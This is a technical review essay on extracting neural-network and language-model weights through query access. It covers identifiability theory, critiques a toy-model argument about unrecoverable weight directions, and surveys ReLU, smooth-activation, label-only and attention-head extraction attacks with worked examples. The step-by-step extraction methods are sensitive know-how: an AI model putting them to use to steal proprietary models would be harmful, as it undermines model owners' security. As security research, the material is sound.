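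The next block receives these hidden states. RMSNorm rescales each vector separately, which leaves the span unchanged as long as no gain is zero, so the matrices applied to the normalized states also receive inputs in essentially every direction. A toy model whose inputs occupy one-eighth of the hidden space is therefore a poor guide to Llama-3.1-8B.

The outputs of attention sublayers are more concentrated, with an effective rank between 57 and 65 per cent of the width in the same three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. But the model adds each attention output to the existing hidden state, so this concentration doesn't limit the inputs to later matrices.

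The 2024 attack provides similar evidence about deployed models. It found the full width of all five OpenAI models using only prompts, so the activations produced by token sequences spanned every dimension at the final layer. This result doesn't establish the span at every layer below.

This picture is consistent with the finding in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) that the hidden states of a single prompt are nearly one-dimensional in the middle layers of many models. The cause is the beginning-of-text token, whose hidden state becomes a thousand or more times longer than those of the other tokens and dominates the largest singular value. When the researchers prevented this growth in LLaMA3 8B by removing one feedforward contribution to that token, the entropy of the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling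 to 0.02, which shows that the other hidden states were already varied. Normalization also shrinks the long vector to the same length as the rest before it reaches any weight matrix, so nearly one-dimensional raw hidden states do not mean that W₁ has nearly one-dimensional inputs.

A direction could also be occupied but have no influence on the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimates how many directions affect the output by measuring how it responds to small changes in the hidden state. For Gemma-2-2B on generic text, the estimate was about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions. This too is an effective rank, so the remaining directions may have a weak effect rather than none.

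### Why intrinsic dimension cannot settle the matter

Khilar cites the low intrinsic dimension of learned representations as established, and many measurements support it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak intrinsic dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths between 768 and 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values from 5 to 38 for widths from 768 to 4,096.

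But low intrinsic dimension coexists with a large linear span. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured both in the same models. As models grew wider, the intrinsic dimension stayed around 10, while the number of linear dimensions needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance grew in proportion to the width, reaching the thousands in large models. Trained transformers thus resemble the curve that spans 64 dimensions more than the toy model's flat 8-dimensional input space.

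The intrinsic-dimension figures are also less reliable than they seem. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appear to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions, but Osman, Baroni and Macocco showed that the order reverses when both samples contain the same number of distinct words with the same frequencies (*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, 2026). The estimate also changes with the number of neighbours the method considers.

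Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in any network whose layers stretch distances by a bounded factor. The usual estimates nevertheless rise through the early layers, so they must be measuring something else. Schulte and Rügamer suggest the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

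They also point out that the exact intrinsic dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero. There are only countably many finite token sequences, so the hidden states form a countable set, and any countable set has dimension zero. The dimension is zero whether the hidden states span all 4,096 dimensions or only eight, so we can't use it to determine whether W₁ has free directions. We can determine this from the linear span, which is meaningful even for a finite set of prompts.

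### Extra neurons

For the second fibre, Khilar adds two neurons with identical incoming weights w and opposite outgoing weights c and −c. Their contributions, c·tanh(w·x) and −c·tanh(w·x), cancel for every input. The sublayer now has 34 neurons instead of 32 but computes the same function.

This shows that an outsider cannot rule out superfluous neurons, but not that the weights of a given sublayer are ambiguous. An outsider who knows that the width is 32 can exclude the 34-neuron version. The same ambiguity could arise within a 32-neuron sublayer only if two of its neurons had matching incoming weights and cancelling outgoing ones, and such settings have measure zero. Khilar accepts this point in the proposition itself, using a classical uniqueness theorem for tanh networks to treat the smallest network that computes the function as determined.

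Someone who wants a working copy can use the smallest equivalent sublayer, which produces the same outputs as the padded one and takes less computation.

### Outputs without their prompts

The third fibre comes from replacing B with BR, where R is any invertible 8 × 8 matrix. As s runs over all lists of eight numbers, so does Rs, so the model produces the same set of hidden states as before, but in response to different inputs. For instance, if R doubles every entry of s, the input s now gives the hidden state that 2s used to give.

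An outsider who saw only an unlabelled set of hidden states could not detect this change, but a customer of a public interface could, because the customer knows which prompt led to which answer. If a provider swapped the embeddings of the tokens for "cat" and "dog", the set of all possible hidden states for one-token prompts would stay the same, but anyone who sent the prompt "cat" would notice that the answer had changed. Carlini and colleagues define what the outsider knows as whatever can be inferred from pairs of prompts and outputs. Khilar starts from hidden states g(p) that are known for each prompt p, but then defines the observable as the set of hidden states, which discards the pairing.

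The fourth fibre depends on the same choice. If the outsider sees only the set, how often each input occurs makes no difference. With a real interface, the outsider picks the prompts, and their distribution is not a property of the model.

Restoring the pairs does not remove the first fibre. If no prompt produces an input with a component in some direction, knowing the prompts does not help to find the weights that act on that direction. The first fibre is the only one of the four that would hide the weights of a sublayer of known width from an ordinary customer, and it arises only if the inputs leave part of the hidden space unused.

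### What follows if the fibres are real

Suppose a deployed model did have a large fibre of the first kind. As with any fibre, no one could recover the owner's exact W₁, but a copy that used W₁ + Δ instead would give the same answers.

The fibre even makes copying easier in one respect. In the toy model, B, W₁ and W₂ have 512, 2,048 and 2,048 entries, or 4,608 in total. An outsider who wants to reproduce the function needs to know W₁ only on the column space of B, which takes 256 numbers instead of 2,048. That lowers the total to 2,816, and the outsider can fill in the 1,792 unrecoverable numbers arbitrarily.

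Two copies with different values of Δ could still behave differently later if someone added new tokens or retrained the embeddings. Inputs might then acquire components in directions that were previously unreachable, and the arbitrary weights would affect the output. The fibre would therefore help an owner protect the ability to develop the model further, but it would not help prevent imitation of the current model.

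The fibre also does not explain why the 2024 attack stopped. If we set k = 64 in the toy model, the inputs fill the hidden space and the first fibre vanishes. The singular value decomposition would still not help the outsider find W₁, because the outsider would not know the sublayer's inputs. When k = 8, most of W₁ is not identifiable, but the 2024 method does not recover the part that affects the outputs either.

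Khilar acknowledges many of the limits. He describes the note's geometric language as "organizing, not enabling", attributes its main results to classical theory and does not attempt to recover the sublayer. He also leaves open both the impossibility theorem and a matching method for recovering whatever is identifiable. The toy-model proofs are correct, but the claim to have found the reason for the barrier in real models goes beyond the evidence.

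### The strongest version of the case

A better argument would rely on directions that the network hardly uses, rather than ones it never uses. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had already described the first fibre in general terms in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a layer's activations don't use a direction anywhere in a dataset, each neuron in the next layer can have any weight along that direction without changing the network's output on that dataset. They add that exact cases never occur in real networks, but approximate ones may be common.

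Suppose the hidden states have a typical size δ along some direction. Changing a neuron's weight for that direction by t changes the neuron's input by about tδ. If the outsider cannot detect input changes smaller than 0.01, they can determine the weight to within about 0.01 when δ = 1, but it could be wrong by 10 undetected when δ = 0.001. On an interface that returns rounded or noisy scores, many weights could change substantially without detection, even though every direction is reachable.

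Bushnaq and colleagues describe further sources of this freedom. Mixing is possible not only between ReLU neurons that are active on every input, but between any two that are active on exactly the same inputs. Weights can also be free because they only affect directions that later layers don't use. Neither effect shows up in the span of the hidden states, so a model's hidden states could span the full space even if many of its weights are hard to determine.

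How much this matters seems to vary between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest directions at layer 15 carry at least about a hundredth of the variation of the strongest. If the outsider could estimate W₁ by fitting linear equations, the weights for the weakest directions would lose up to about two decimal digits of accuracy. Those directions also matter to the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues had to keep 96.9 per cent of the dimensions to recover 99 per cent of the performance lost by deleting the hidden state entirely.

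Other results are more favourable to Khilar. The effective rank of Qwen3-4B was only 39 per cent of its width. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examines the part of the hidden space that remains after setting aside the directions most closely tied to the next prediction. This part has thousands of dimensions in every model tested, and more in wider models, but on one set of prompts its effective dimensionality was only 33 to 65 and did not grow with width. These figures are hard to compare with those of Wang and colleagues because the measures and prompts differ. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also finds that the pattern across layers depends on the model family, as the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models show the opposite trend to those of Llama and Gemma.

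The researchers chose the prompts for all these measurements, mostly ordinary text, but an outsider may send anything the interface accepts, including random tokens. In Qwen3-8B, switching from code to Chinese text raised the effective rank from 2,000 to 3,140, so a direction that one kind of text hardly uses may be easy to exercise with another. Weight decay, a common training technique that pushes weights towards zero, can also help the outsider. Bushnaq and colleagues note that it tends to remove weights that have no effect on the training data, so an outsider who guessed zero for the undetermined weights might be nearly right.

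Weights that the answers to a set of prompts barely constrain also have little effect on those answers, so an outsider who gets these weights wrong still has a good copy for those prompts. The copy would fail on any unusual prompt that strongly exercised a direction the other prompts barely use. Such a prompt would also reveal the missing weights, but the outsider would first have to find it among all the token sequences that the interface accepts.

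## Feedforward networks: weights recovered through several layers

A plain feedforward network is a stack of layers like those inside a transformer's feedforward sublayers, without attention, normalization or residual connections. By 1994 mathematicians had proved that the outputs of certain deep feedforward networks determine all their weights, apart from trivial symmetries. Those weights were therefore identifiable, but until 2025 no method could reliably recover weights beyond the third hidden layer.

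The theorems and the attacks both assume chosen-vector access, so the outsider may feed in any list of real numbers.

### Why tanh networks have unique weights

The function tanh is odd (tanh(−z) = −tanh(z)), so reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Reordering the neurons also leaves it unchanged. A layer of m tanh neurons therefore has 2ᵐ × m! equivalent parameter settings, or about 10⁴⁵ for the 32 neurons in Khilar's toy model.

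Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons has no other ambiguities, provided that no smaller network computes the same function. This condition excludes neurons with no outgoing weight, neurons whose output is constant, and pairs of neurons that compute the same function up to sign. The fibre is then a finite set of points, and any one of them is as useful to an outsider as the original weights.

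Complex numbers help explain why the outputs contain so much information. For real z, tanh(z) stays between −1 and 1, but on the imaginary axis it becomes infinite at points called poles, the nearest of which are z = ±iπ/2. A neuron that contributes 5·tanh(2x − 6) to the output has its nearest poles at x = 3 ± iπ/4. An incoming weight a puts the nearest poles at a height of π/(2|a|), so a height of π/4 means the weight is 2 or −2. The horizontal position, 3, then gives the bias, and the rate at which the output grows near the pole gives the outgoing weight. An outsider can't enter complex inputs, but the values of such a smooth function on the real line determine its values at complex points too.

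In 1994 Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks. Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to the second layer grows without limit and passes through infinitely many values at which tanh is infinite. The second layer's poles therefore accumulate around the first layer's, and the third layer's around the second's. Fefferman used this pattern to prove that the outputs determine the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to reorderings and sign flips. The theorem excludes special cases, such as weights equal to zero, but holds for generic weights.

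The proof assumes complete and exact knowledge of infinitely many outputs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that the proof gave no effective procedure for finding the weights.

### ReLU networks and their hidden symmetries

ReLU neurons can also be reordered, but they allow rescaling by a positive number instead of a sign flip. Flipping a ReLU neuron's sign changes the function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

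The uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks are based on where neurons switch on and off. A first-layer neuron switches along a hyperplane in the input space. A second-layer neuron switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses one of those hyperplanes. Rolnick and Kording (2020) showed that the arrangement of these surfaces can reveal all the weights up to reordering and rescaling. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) restates the conditions. The surfaces must cross in general position, the slope of the output must change whenever a neuron switches on or off, and the surfaces of any two neurons in adjacent layers must meet.

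Not every network satisfies the last condition, so mathematicians asked which architectures have any identifiable weight settings. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that such settings exist when layers never get wider from input to output, though their theorem compares each setting only with other generic ones. Grigsby and colleagues covered networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In May 2026, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide. The number of dimensions the outputs can determine is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs has 1,249,802 parameters, and rescaling removes only 2,048 dimensions.

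Even in these architectures, exceptions occupy a positive volume of parameter space. For example, a second-layer neuron receives only non-negative inputs from the ReLUs below it, so it never switches on if its bias and incoming weights are all negative. Small changes to those weights then don't change any output. If a neuron has eight inputs and the signs of its weights and bias are random, this happens with probability 1/512.

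Grigsby and colleagues describe several other sources of hidden symmetries. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never active at the same time, the weight between them has no effect. A later layer can also erase distinctions that earlier layers created. And if all the vectors reaching a layer lie in a smaller subspace, the next neuron's weights are not uniquely determined, as in the first fibre of Khilar's toy model. In experiments with random weights, the estimated probability that a network has no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as depth increased, but rose towards one as the width and input dimension grew together.

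Examining layers a few at a time can miss some of these symmetries. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. They also describe all the sets of weights that compute the same function as a given generic network with two hidden layers and a bottleneck, and give a polynomial-time test for whether two sets of weights are equivalent in this way. Whether a ReLU network is identifiable therefore depends on its particular weights as well as its architecture.

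### Reading a neuron from its kink

A single neuron is enough to illustrate the basic step of the ReLU attacks. Suppose the neuron contributes 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) to the output, and the rest of the network contributes an unknown function that is linear nearby. The outsider queries inputs along a straight line until the slope of the output changes, then locates the change by repeatedly halving the interval. In this example, the search ends at (2, 0), which is called a critical point because 2x₁ − x₂ − 4 equals zero there.

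The outsider now takes a small step of size ε from the critical point and an equal step in the opposite direction. Adding the two outputs and subtracting twice the output at the critical point cancels every linear contribution. What remains is 3 times the absolute change in the neuron's input:

- 6ε for a step along x₁;
- 3ε for a step along x₂;
- 3ε for a step that increases both by ε.

The first two measurements show that one weight is twice as large as the other. If the weights had the same sign, the last measurement would be 9ε, so their signs must be opposite. The weights are therefore proportional to (2, −1), and the bias follows because the neuron's input is zero at (2, 0).

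The unknown scale does not matter, since rescaling is a symmetry. But the neuron 3·ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 4), which is active on the other side of the kink, gives the same three measurements. The two neurons differ by the linear function 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 12. Near this point, the outsider cannot separate that function from the linear contribution of the other neurons, so determining which side is active takes further work.

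The attack cannot continue to the next layer without the signs. An outsider who knows the first layer completely can calculate what enters the second layer for any input, and can then attack the second layer the same way. A single wrong sign would make those calculations wrong.

In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this approach to recover a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. It took about three million queries and less than an hour. For deeper layers, their general method tried every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. The deepest network they recovered had three hidden layers, with 20, 10 and 10 neurons.

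Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a statistical test. They start at a critical point and choose a small change that affects the target neuron's input much more than that of other neurons. This change tends to move the output noticeably on the neuron's active side, while the ReLU blocks it on the inactive side. Comparing the two sides can mislead at any one point, so they repeat the comparison at 200 critical points and take the overall result. Together with special methods for the first and last hidden layers, the test recovered all 2,048 signs in the 1.2-million-parameter network in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

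Recovering the signs had seemed to require exponential time only because the known method did. The network's answers already contained the information that determined the signs, so the new method needed no additional kind of access.

### Beyond the third hidden layer

Canales-Martínez and colleagues had assumed that the outsider already knew every neuron's weights up to sign, but nobody had recovered such weights for deep networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier attack ran for 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each without finishing the fourth layer. The paper traces such failures to two mistakes in the method.

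One of them involves the directions in which a small change to the input can move the deeper layers. The change can pass only through neurons that are active at that input. If just three neurons in the second layer are active, the inputs to the fourth layer can move in at most three directions, even if five neurons in the third layer are active. The kink of a fourth-layer neuron then provides too few equations to determine its weights. In a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6 per cent of the fourth-layer critical points gave a unique answer.

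Liu and colleagues recovered a neuron's weights by combining several of its critical points. Each point leaves a range of possible weights, but different earlier neurons are active at different points, so the ranges differ and their intersection can be a single answer up to scale. Using pairs of points made at least 90 per cent of the critical points useful. Other inputs supplied the information that had seemed to be missing because only a small number of directions were available near one input.

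The earlier method also mistook kinks from deeper layers for kinks in the layer under attack. Two critical points of a deeper neuron can produce consistent but false weights if the same neurons are active in between. Liu and colleagues filter these out by checking whether the supposedly flat surface bends where no known neuron would cause a bend, and by discarding groups of points that are suspiciously small or incomplete.

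With these changes, they extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons from start to finish. The smaller one had 784 inputs, for images of handwritten digits, and took about 300 million queries and less than two hours. The larger one had 3,072 inputs and took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. In the smaller network, they recovered 99.7 per cent of the weights that could affect the output in the region they searched, but the twenty or so missing weights affected roughly a quarter of the inputs. Most of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is easy to recover, so the percentage of recovered weights is a poor measure of the copy's quality.

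Insufficient precision stopped the attack on a third network, which had eight layers of 16 neurons. When the researchers supplied exact weights for the earlier layers, they recovered at least 93 per cent of the relevant weights in each layer from the fourth onwards. When they relied on their own estimates, errors accumulated, and the attack ended at the seventh layer with only 12 of 16 neurons found, at low precision. These experiments used 64-bit outputs, which are far more precise than those of a typical language-model interface.

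Liu and colleagues also classified the weights they missed. In the smaller eight-neuron network, about 104 weights (a full matrix between two hidden layers has 64) never affected the output within the search region, because the two neurons they connect were never active together. No method could recover these weights from inputs in that region, and a copy doesn't need them.

Another eight weights did affect the output, but the method could not recover them. A critical point of the later neuron reveals such a weight only if the earlier neuron is active there. The earlier neuron was never active at those points, although both neurons could be active elsewhere. Doubling the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 did not recover any of the eight. Later work on label-only outputs showed that a method that also uses kinks in the following layer can recover weights of this kind, so the failure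 did not mean that the weights were unidentifiable.

### Activations without kinks

GELU and SiLU, two activation functions common in transformers, are smooth, with no kinks. GELU(z) is z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Canales-Martínez and colleagues said their attack would not extend to smooth functions.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works for activation functions that become almost linear outside a narrow region, including GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid. The attack compares the nearly linear zones on either side of that region and uses higher derivatives to isolate a neuron. For several of these functions, recovering a neuron's weights up to scale and sign is easier than for ReLU, and the attacker can also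 identify an unknown activation function.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, use curvature instead. For a sublayer W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the matrix of second derivatives of the r-th output is

Hᵣ(x) = Σⱼ cᵣⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j and cᵣⱼ is its outgoing weight to output r. Every output mixes the same matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ in different proportions. A single mixture can be split up in many ways, but requiring the same directions to explain many mixtures removes most of this freedom.

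The matrix wwᵀ is the same for w and −w, so this method also loses the sign of w. The sign matters, as it does with ReLU, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, and the same equation holds for SiLU.

Hasan and Vassilev attacked feedforward sublayers in small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They estimated second derivatives from the outputs at nearby inputs, which takes 2d² + 1 queries for inputs of width d, or 8,193 for d = 64. Each query returns all the outputs, so they could use the same queries to estimate second derivatives for 16 different mixtures of the outputs. This gives 33,280 numbers, while each neuron adds 79 unknowns, 63 for its direction and one for its strength in each of the 16 mixtures. By this count, the method could determine at most 421 neurons.

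The recovered directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.919 with the true ones for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. A cosine of 0.919 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, so the recovery is much rougher than in the ReLU attacks. Hasan and Vassilev still built a working substitute by fixing these directions and fitting the other parameters to further queries. The classifier containing the substitute agreed with the original on more than 92 per cent of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise disrupted the attack at its original step size, but adapting the step size restored the cosines to about 0.92 and 0.91.

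The outsider in this experiment feeds vectors directly into one sublayer and reads its raw output, and so recovers weights of the kind transformers use without having to work through the layers above or below. Gated feedforward layers, which multiply two branches together, need a different analysis.

### When the interface returns only a label

An image classifier may return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", without scores. The outsider then cannot measure slopes or second derivatives, but they can find the boundary between two labels by searching between a "dog" input and a "car" input.

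This boundary is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches. In their EUROCRYPT 2025 attack, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues follow a flat piece until it bends. In an input space of d dimensions, the two pieces at the bend meet in a flat space of d − 2 dimensions, which lies within the (d − 1)-dimensional hyperplane where the neuron switches. A second bend caused by the same neuron elsewhere usually supplies the missing dimension. To find the sign, they compare how soon the boundary bends again on each side. It tends to bend sooner on the neuron's active side, where a change affects later neurons more strongly.

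They report that the number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with the size of the network. Their main example had four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, whereas the previous label-only attack had handled at most four neurons. The method could not recover the output layer, which has no ReLUs, but *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) gives a polynomial method for recovering that layer.

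In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025, published at CRYPTO 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo challenged the polynomial claim. They pointed out that the attack assumes an outsider can find bends for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. In trained networks, they found neurons that were almost always active, and the number of queries needed to see some of them switch off grew exponentially with depth. Ignoring such a neuron causes errors in the next layer that can stop the attack. If the neuron never switches off, no number of queries will produce a bend.

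Cross-layer extraction handles neurons that rarely or never switch off. While such a neuron is active, it computes the linear function w·x + b, so a neuron in the next layer with weight v on it receives v(w·x + b). The next neuron's bends reveal the combined weights vw, just as the outputs of abx reveal the product ab. If the first neuron never switches off, the outsider can divide these combined weights between the two layers in any way that keeps it active and still reproduce the function. If it switches off on very rare inputs, the copy may be wrong on those inputs.

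The two sides partly have different goals in mind. Recovering the exact weights of a neuron that almost never switches can take exponentially many queries, but reproducing its behaviour on nearly all inputs may not. They also disagree about how common such neurons are. Carlini and colleagues considered them rare, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained networks. But Ito and colleagues' objection is about what happens as networks get deeper, so a few shallow examples without such neurons don't refute it.

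The experiments also fell short of demonstrating the full algorithm. On their trained network, Carlini and colleagues tested sign recovery with access to the network's internals. They later added an attack that used only labels, but they ran it on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, orthogonal weight matrices, and biases that kept each neuron active about half the time. Ito, Miura and Todo explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that this design makes the signs much easier to find.

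In a September 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues recovered trained networks using only labels. They find each neuron's sign by comparing the boundary's orientation on the two sides of each bend with the neuron's own direction, which requires no extra queries. The orientation relative to that direction varies more on the active side. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron, while the older method found 337 from the same bends. They also used cross-layer extraction to find the weights that Liu and colleagues could not recover.

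The complete attack worked on four networks of width 16, two with four hidden layers and two with six. It recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1 per cent of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were Gaussian noise, so agreement on images could differ. A neuron that noise rarely activates may also matter more for real data.

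| Attack | Outputs | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Scores | 1 of width 128 | 100,609 | 3 million | 30 |
| Liu and colleagues | Scores | 8 of width 8 | 6,793 | 300 million | 44,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Scores | 8 of width 8 | 25,178 | 930 million | 37,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 4 of width 16 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
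| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 6 of width 16 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

The label-only attacks used almost all their queries to collect bends. Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many bends for the six-layer networks as for the four-layer ones, which accounts for the 20-fold increase in queries. Two depths are too few to establish whether the number of queries grows exponentially with depth, but even the four-layer attack took far more queries than a customer could send to a large commercial model.

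### How far the lesson carries to transformers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues blamed non-linearity for their attack stopping after one layer. In feedforward networks, non-linearity makes extraction possible, because the kinks and curves in the activation functions help separate one neuron from another. Smooth activations no longer rule out this kind of attack. Some earlier attacks took exponential time to search for neurons' signs, and some failed after three layers, but both problems turned out to be limits of the methods known at the time. This history is a reason to doubt that a layer is unrecoverable just because nobody has recovered it.

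But all of these advances were made on networks with unrestricted inputs. Every method relies on small steps in directions that the outsider chooses, which are impossible in a language model that accepts only tokens. Replacing one token with another moves the hidden state by a fixed amount, and the outsider cannot halve that amount to find a critical point.

Fefferman's uniqueness proof needs the network's outputs on a continuous range of inputs. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many possible inputs, and two different networks can give the same outputs on all of them. The uniqueness theorems therefore cannot prove that a transformer's weights are identifiable from tokens, but the fact that they don't apply is not evidence that the weights are unidentifiable.

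A ReLU neuron that is always active is exactly linear, so part of its weights can be impossible to recover from the outputs. A GELU neuron is never exactly linear. When its input is 6, its output differs from 6 by about 6 × 10⁻⁹. In principle this difference still carries information about the neuron, but an interface that returns 16-bit numbers would round it away. A symmetry that hides weights in a ReLU network can therefore become a precision problem in a transformer with GELU.

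Even an outsider with direct access to a sublayer would need many queries if the model is large. Hasan and Vassilev need 2d² + 1 queries for one set of second derivatives, where d is the width. At the width of 4,096 used in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, that would be 33.6 million queries. The number grows only with the square of the width, so for someone who can choose the input vectors, the obstacle is how many queries they can make.

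## Attention layers: what the outputs fix and what they leave free

An outsider who can feed arbitrary vectors to a single attention head can recover its effective parameters. In August 2026, two groups extended this result to layers with several heads. Researchers have since proved theorems about deep stacks of attention layers, but only for architectures simpler than those in language models.

### Four matrices, two products

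Suppose a head receives vectors of width d and computes queries, keys and values of width r. Its key matrix K and query matrix Q are both r × d. The score between the query at position j and the key at position i is the inner product of Kxᵢ and Qxⱼ, which equals xᵢᵀKᵀQxⱼ, where xᵢ is the input vector at position i. K and Q therefore affect the output only through the d × d score matrix S = KᵀQ. For any invertible r × r matrix C, replacing K with CK and Q with (Cᵀ)⁻¹Q leaves S unchanged. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) prove in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that this is the only freedom if S has rank r, the highest rank it can have. C has r² entries, so the freedom has r² dimensions.

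The value matrix V and the head's share O of the output matrix behave the same way. The head averages the vectors Vxᵢ and multiplies the result by O. Because averaging is linear, this equals the average of the vectors OVxᵢ, so the head's output depends on V and O only through their product OV. That adds another r² free dimensions, making 2r² per head. Zhao and colleagues list both symmetries and the reordering of heads. For the earlier example, a head of width 128 in a model of width 4,096, this doubles the free dimensions from 16,384 to 32,768, out of about 2.1 million numbers in the four matrices.

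Architectural details change this count. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned bias to every key. The bias shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which doesn't change the result of the softmax, so the outputs leave the bias free and the count goes up. Most recent models encode position with rotations, which lower the count. The rotations sit between K and Q and turn each of 64 planes by a different angle, so C must commute with them. C can then only rotate and rescale within each plane, which cuts the freedom in K and Q from 16,384 dimensions to 128.

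### Recovering one head

Bhattamishra and colleagues study a head that returns a single number for the last position. Each token xᵢ has the value xᵢ·v, where the vector v combines the value and output weights, and the head returns the weighted average of these values. The outsider may send sequences of any length, made of any real vectors.

If the sequence has only one token, softmax gives it a weight of 1, whatever its score. The output is then x·v, so d queries, one for each coordinate, reveal v.

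With two tokens, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function: the weight on the first token is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first token's score minus the last token's. Suppose d = 2 and the outsider has already found that v = (1, 2). They choose e₂ = (0, 1) as the last token and add the probe e₁ = (1, 0) to it to get the first token, (1, 1). The first token has value 3 and the last has value 2, so if the output is 2.75, the weight on the first token must be 0.75. The difference between the scores is e₁ᵀSe₂, the entry in the first row and second column of S. Since σ of that entry is 0.75, the entry is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

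Repeating this for every entry takes d² queries, so d² + d queries recover the whole head. If the probe has a value of zero, the two tokens have equal values and the output does not depend on the attention weights, but adding a second probe with a non-zero value fixes this. The method fails only if v is zero, in which case the head returns zero on every input and its score matrix is not identifiable.

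For a width of 4,096, d² + d is about 16.8 million. Real score matrices have low rank, because r is much smaller than d. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this to reduce the number of queries to a multiple of rd. Each query uses random vectors a and b to measure one number, aᵀSb. The outsider then looks for the matrix that matches all the measurements and has the smallest sum of singular values. With enough measurements, this matrix is S with high probability.

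Rounding matters most when a weight is close to 0 or 1, because the inverse sigmoid is very steep there. If the unknown entry in the example were 10, the output would be 2.99995, which rounds to 3.00 at two decimals and is then consistent with any entry above about 5.3. If the outsider shrinks the last token to (0, 0.05) and uses (1, 0.05) as the first, the difference between the scores is 0.5 and the output is 0.72, which places the entry between 9.4 and 10.2. Bhattamishra and colleagues scale their probes similarly, keeping the weights between about 0.38 and 0.62. They prove that a number of queries proportional to d² is still enough for any desired accuracy, as long as the output error is small enough, the weights have a known bound and the non-zero entries of v are not too close to zero. They also show that, under slightly stronger assumptions, the outsider can recover S even when told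 only whether each output is positive.

Softmax makes an attention head easier to identify. Without it, doubling the score matrix S and halving the combined value matrix v would leave every output unchanged. Henry and colleagues prove that the outputs of one layer with a single softmax head determine both matrices exactly, provided the layer sees at least two tokens and its output is not always zero.

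### Heads with equal scores

A layer with several heads adds their outputs together, so the outsider sees only the sum. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove in their Proposition 7.1 that different weights can then compute the same function. They give every head the same score matrix A and give head i the value vector λᵢb, where b is any non-zero vector and the λᵢ are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. All the heads put the same attention weights on the tokens, so the layer computes exactly what a single head with score matrix A and value vector b would. For example, two heads with value vectors 0.5b and 0.5b give the same outputs as two with 0.9b and 0.1b.

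They conclude that multi-head parameters are not identifiable from queries, and that a guarantee like the single-head one is impossible without further assumptions. This is correct if the guarantee has to cover every weight setting. But their construction works only when heads have identical score matrices, and such settings have measure zero. For heads of width 128 in a model of width 4,096, making two score matrices equal means satisfying about a million independent conditions. The proposition therefore doesn't show that generic multi-head weights are unidentifiable.

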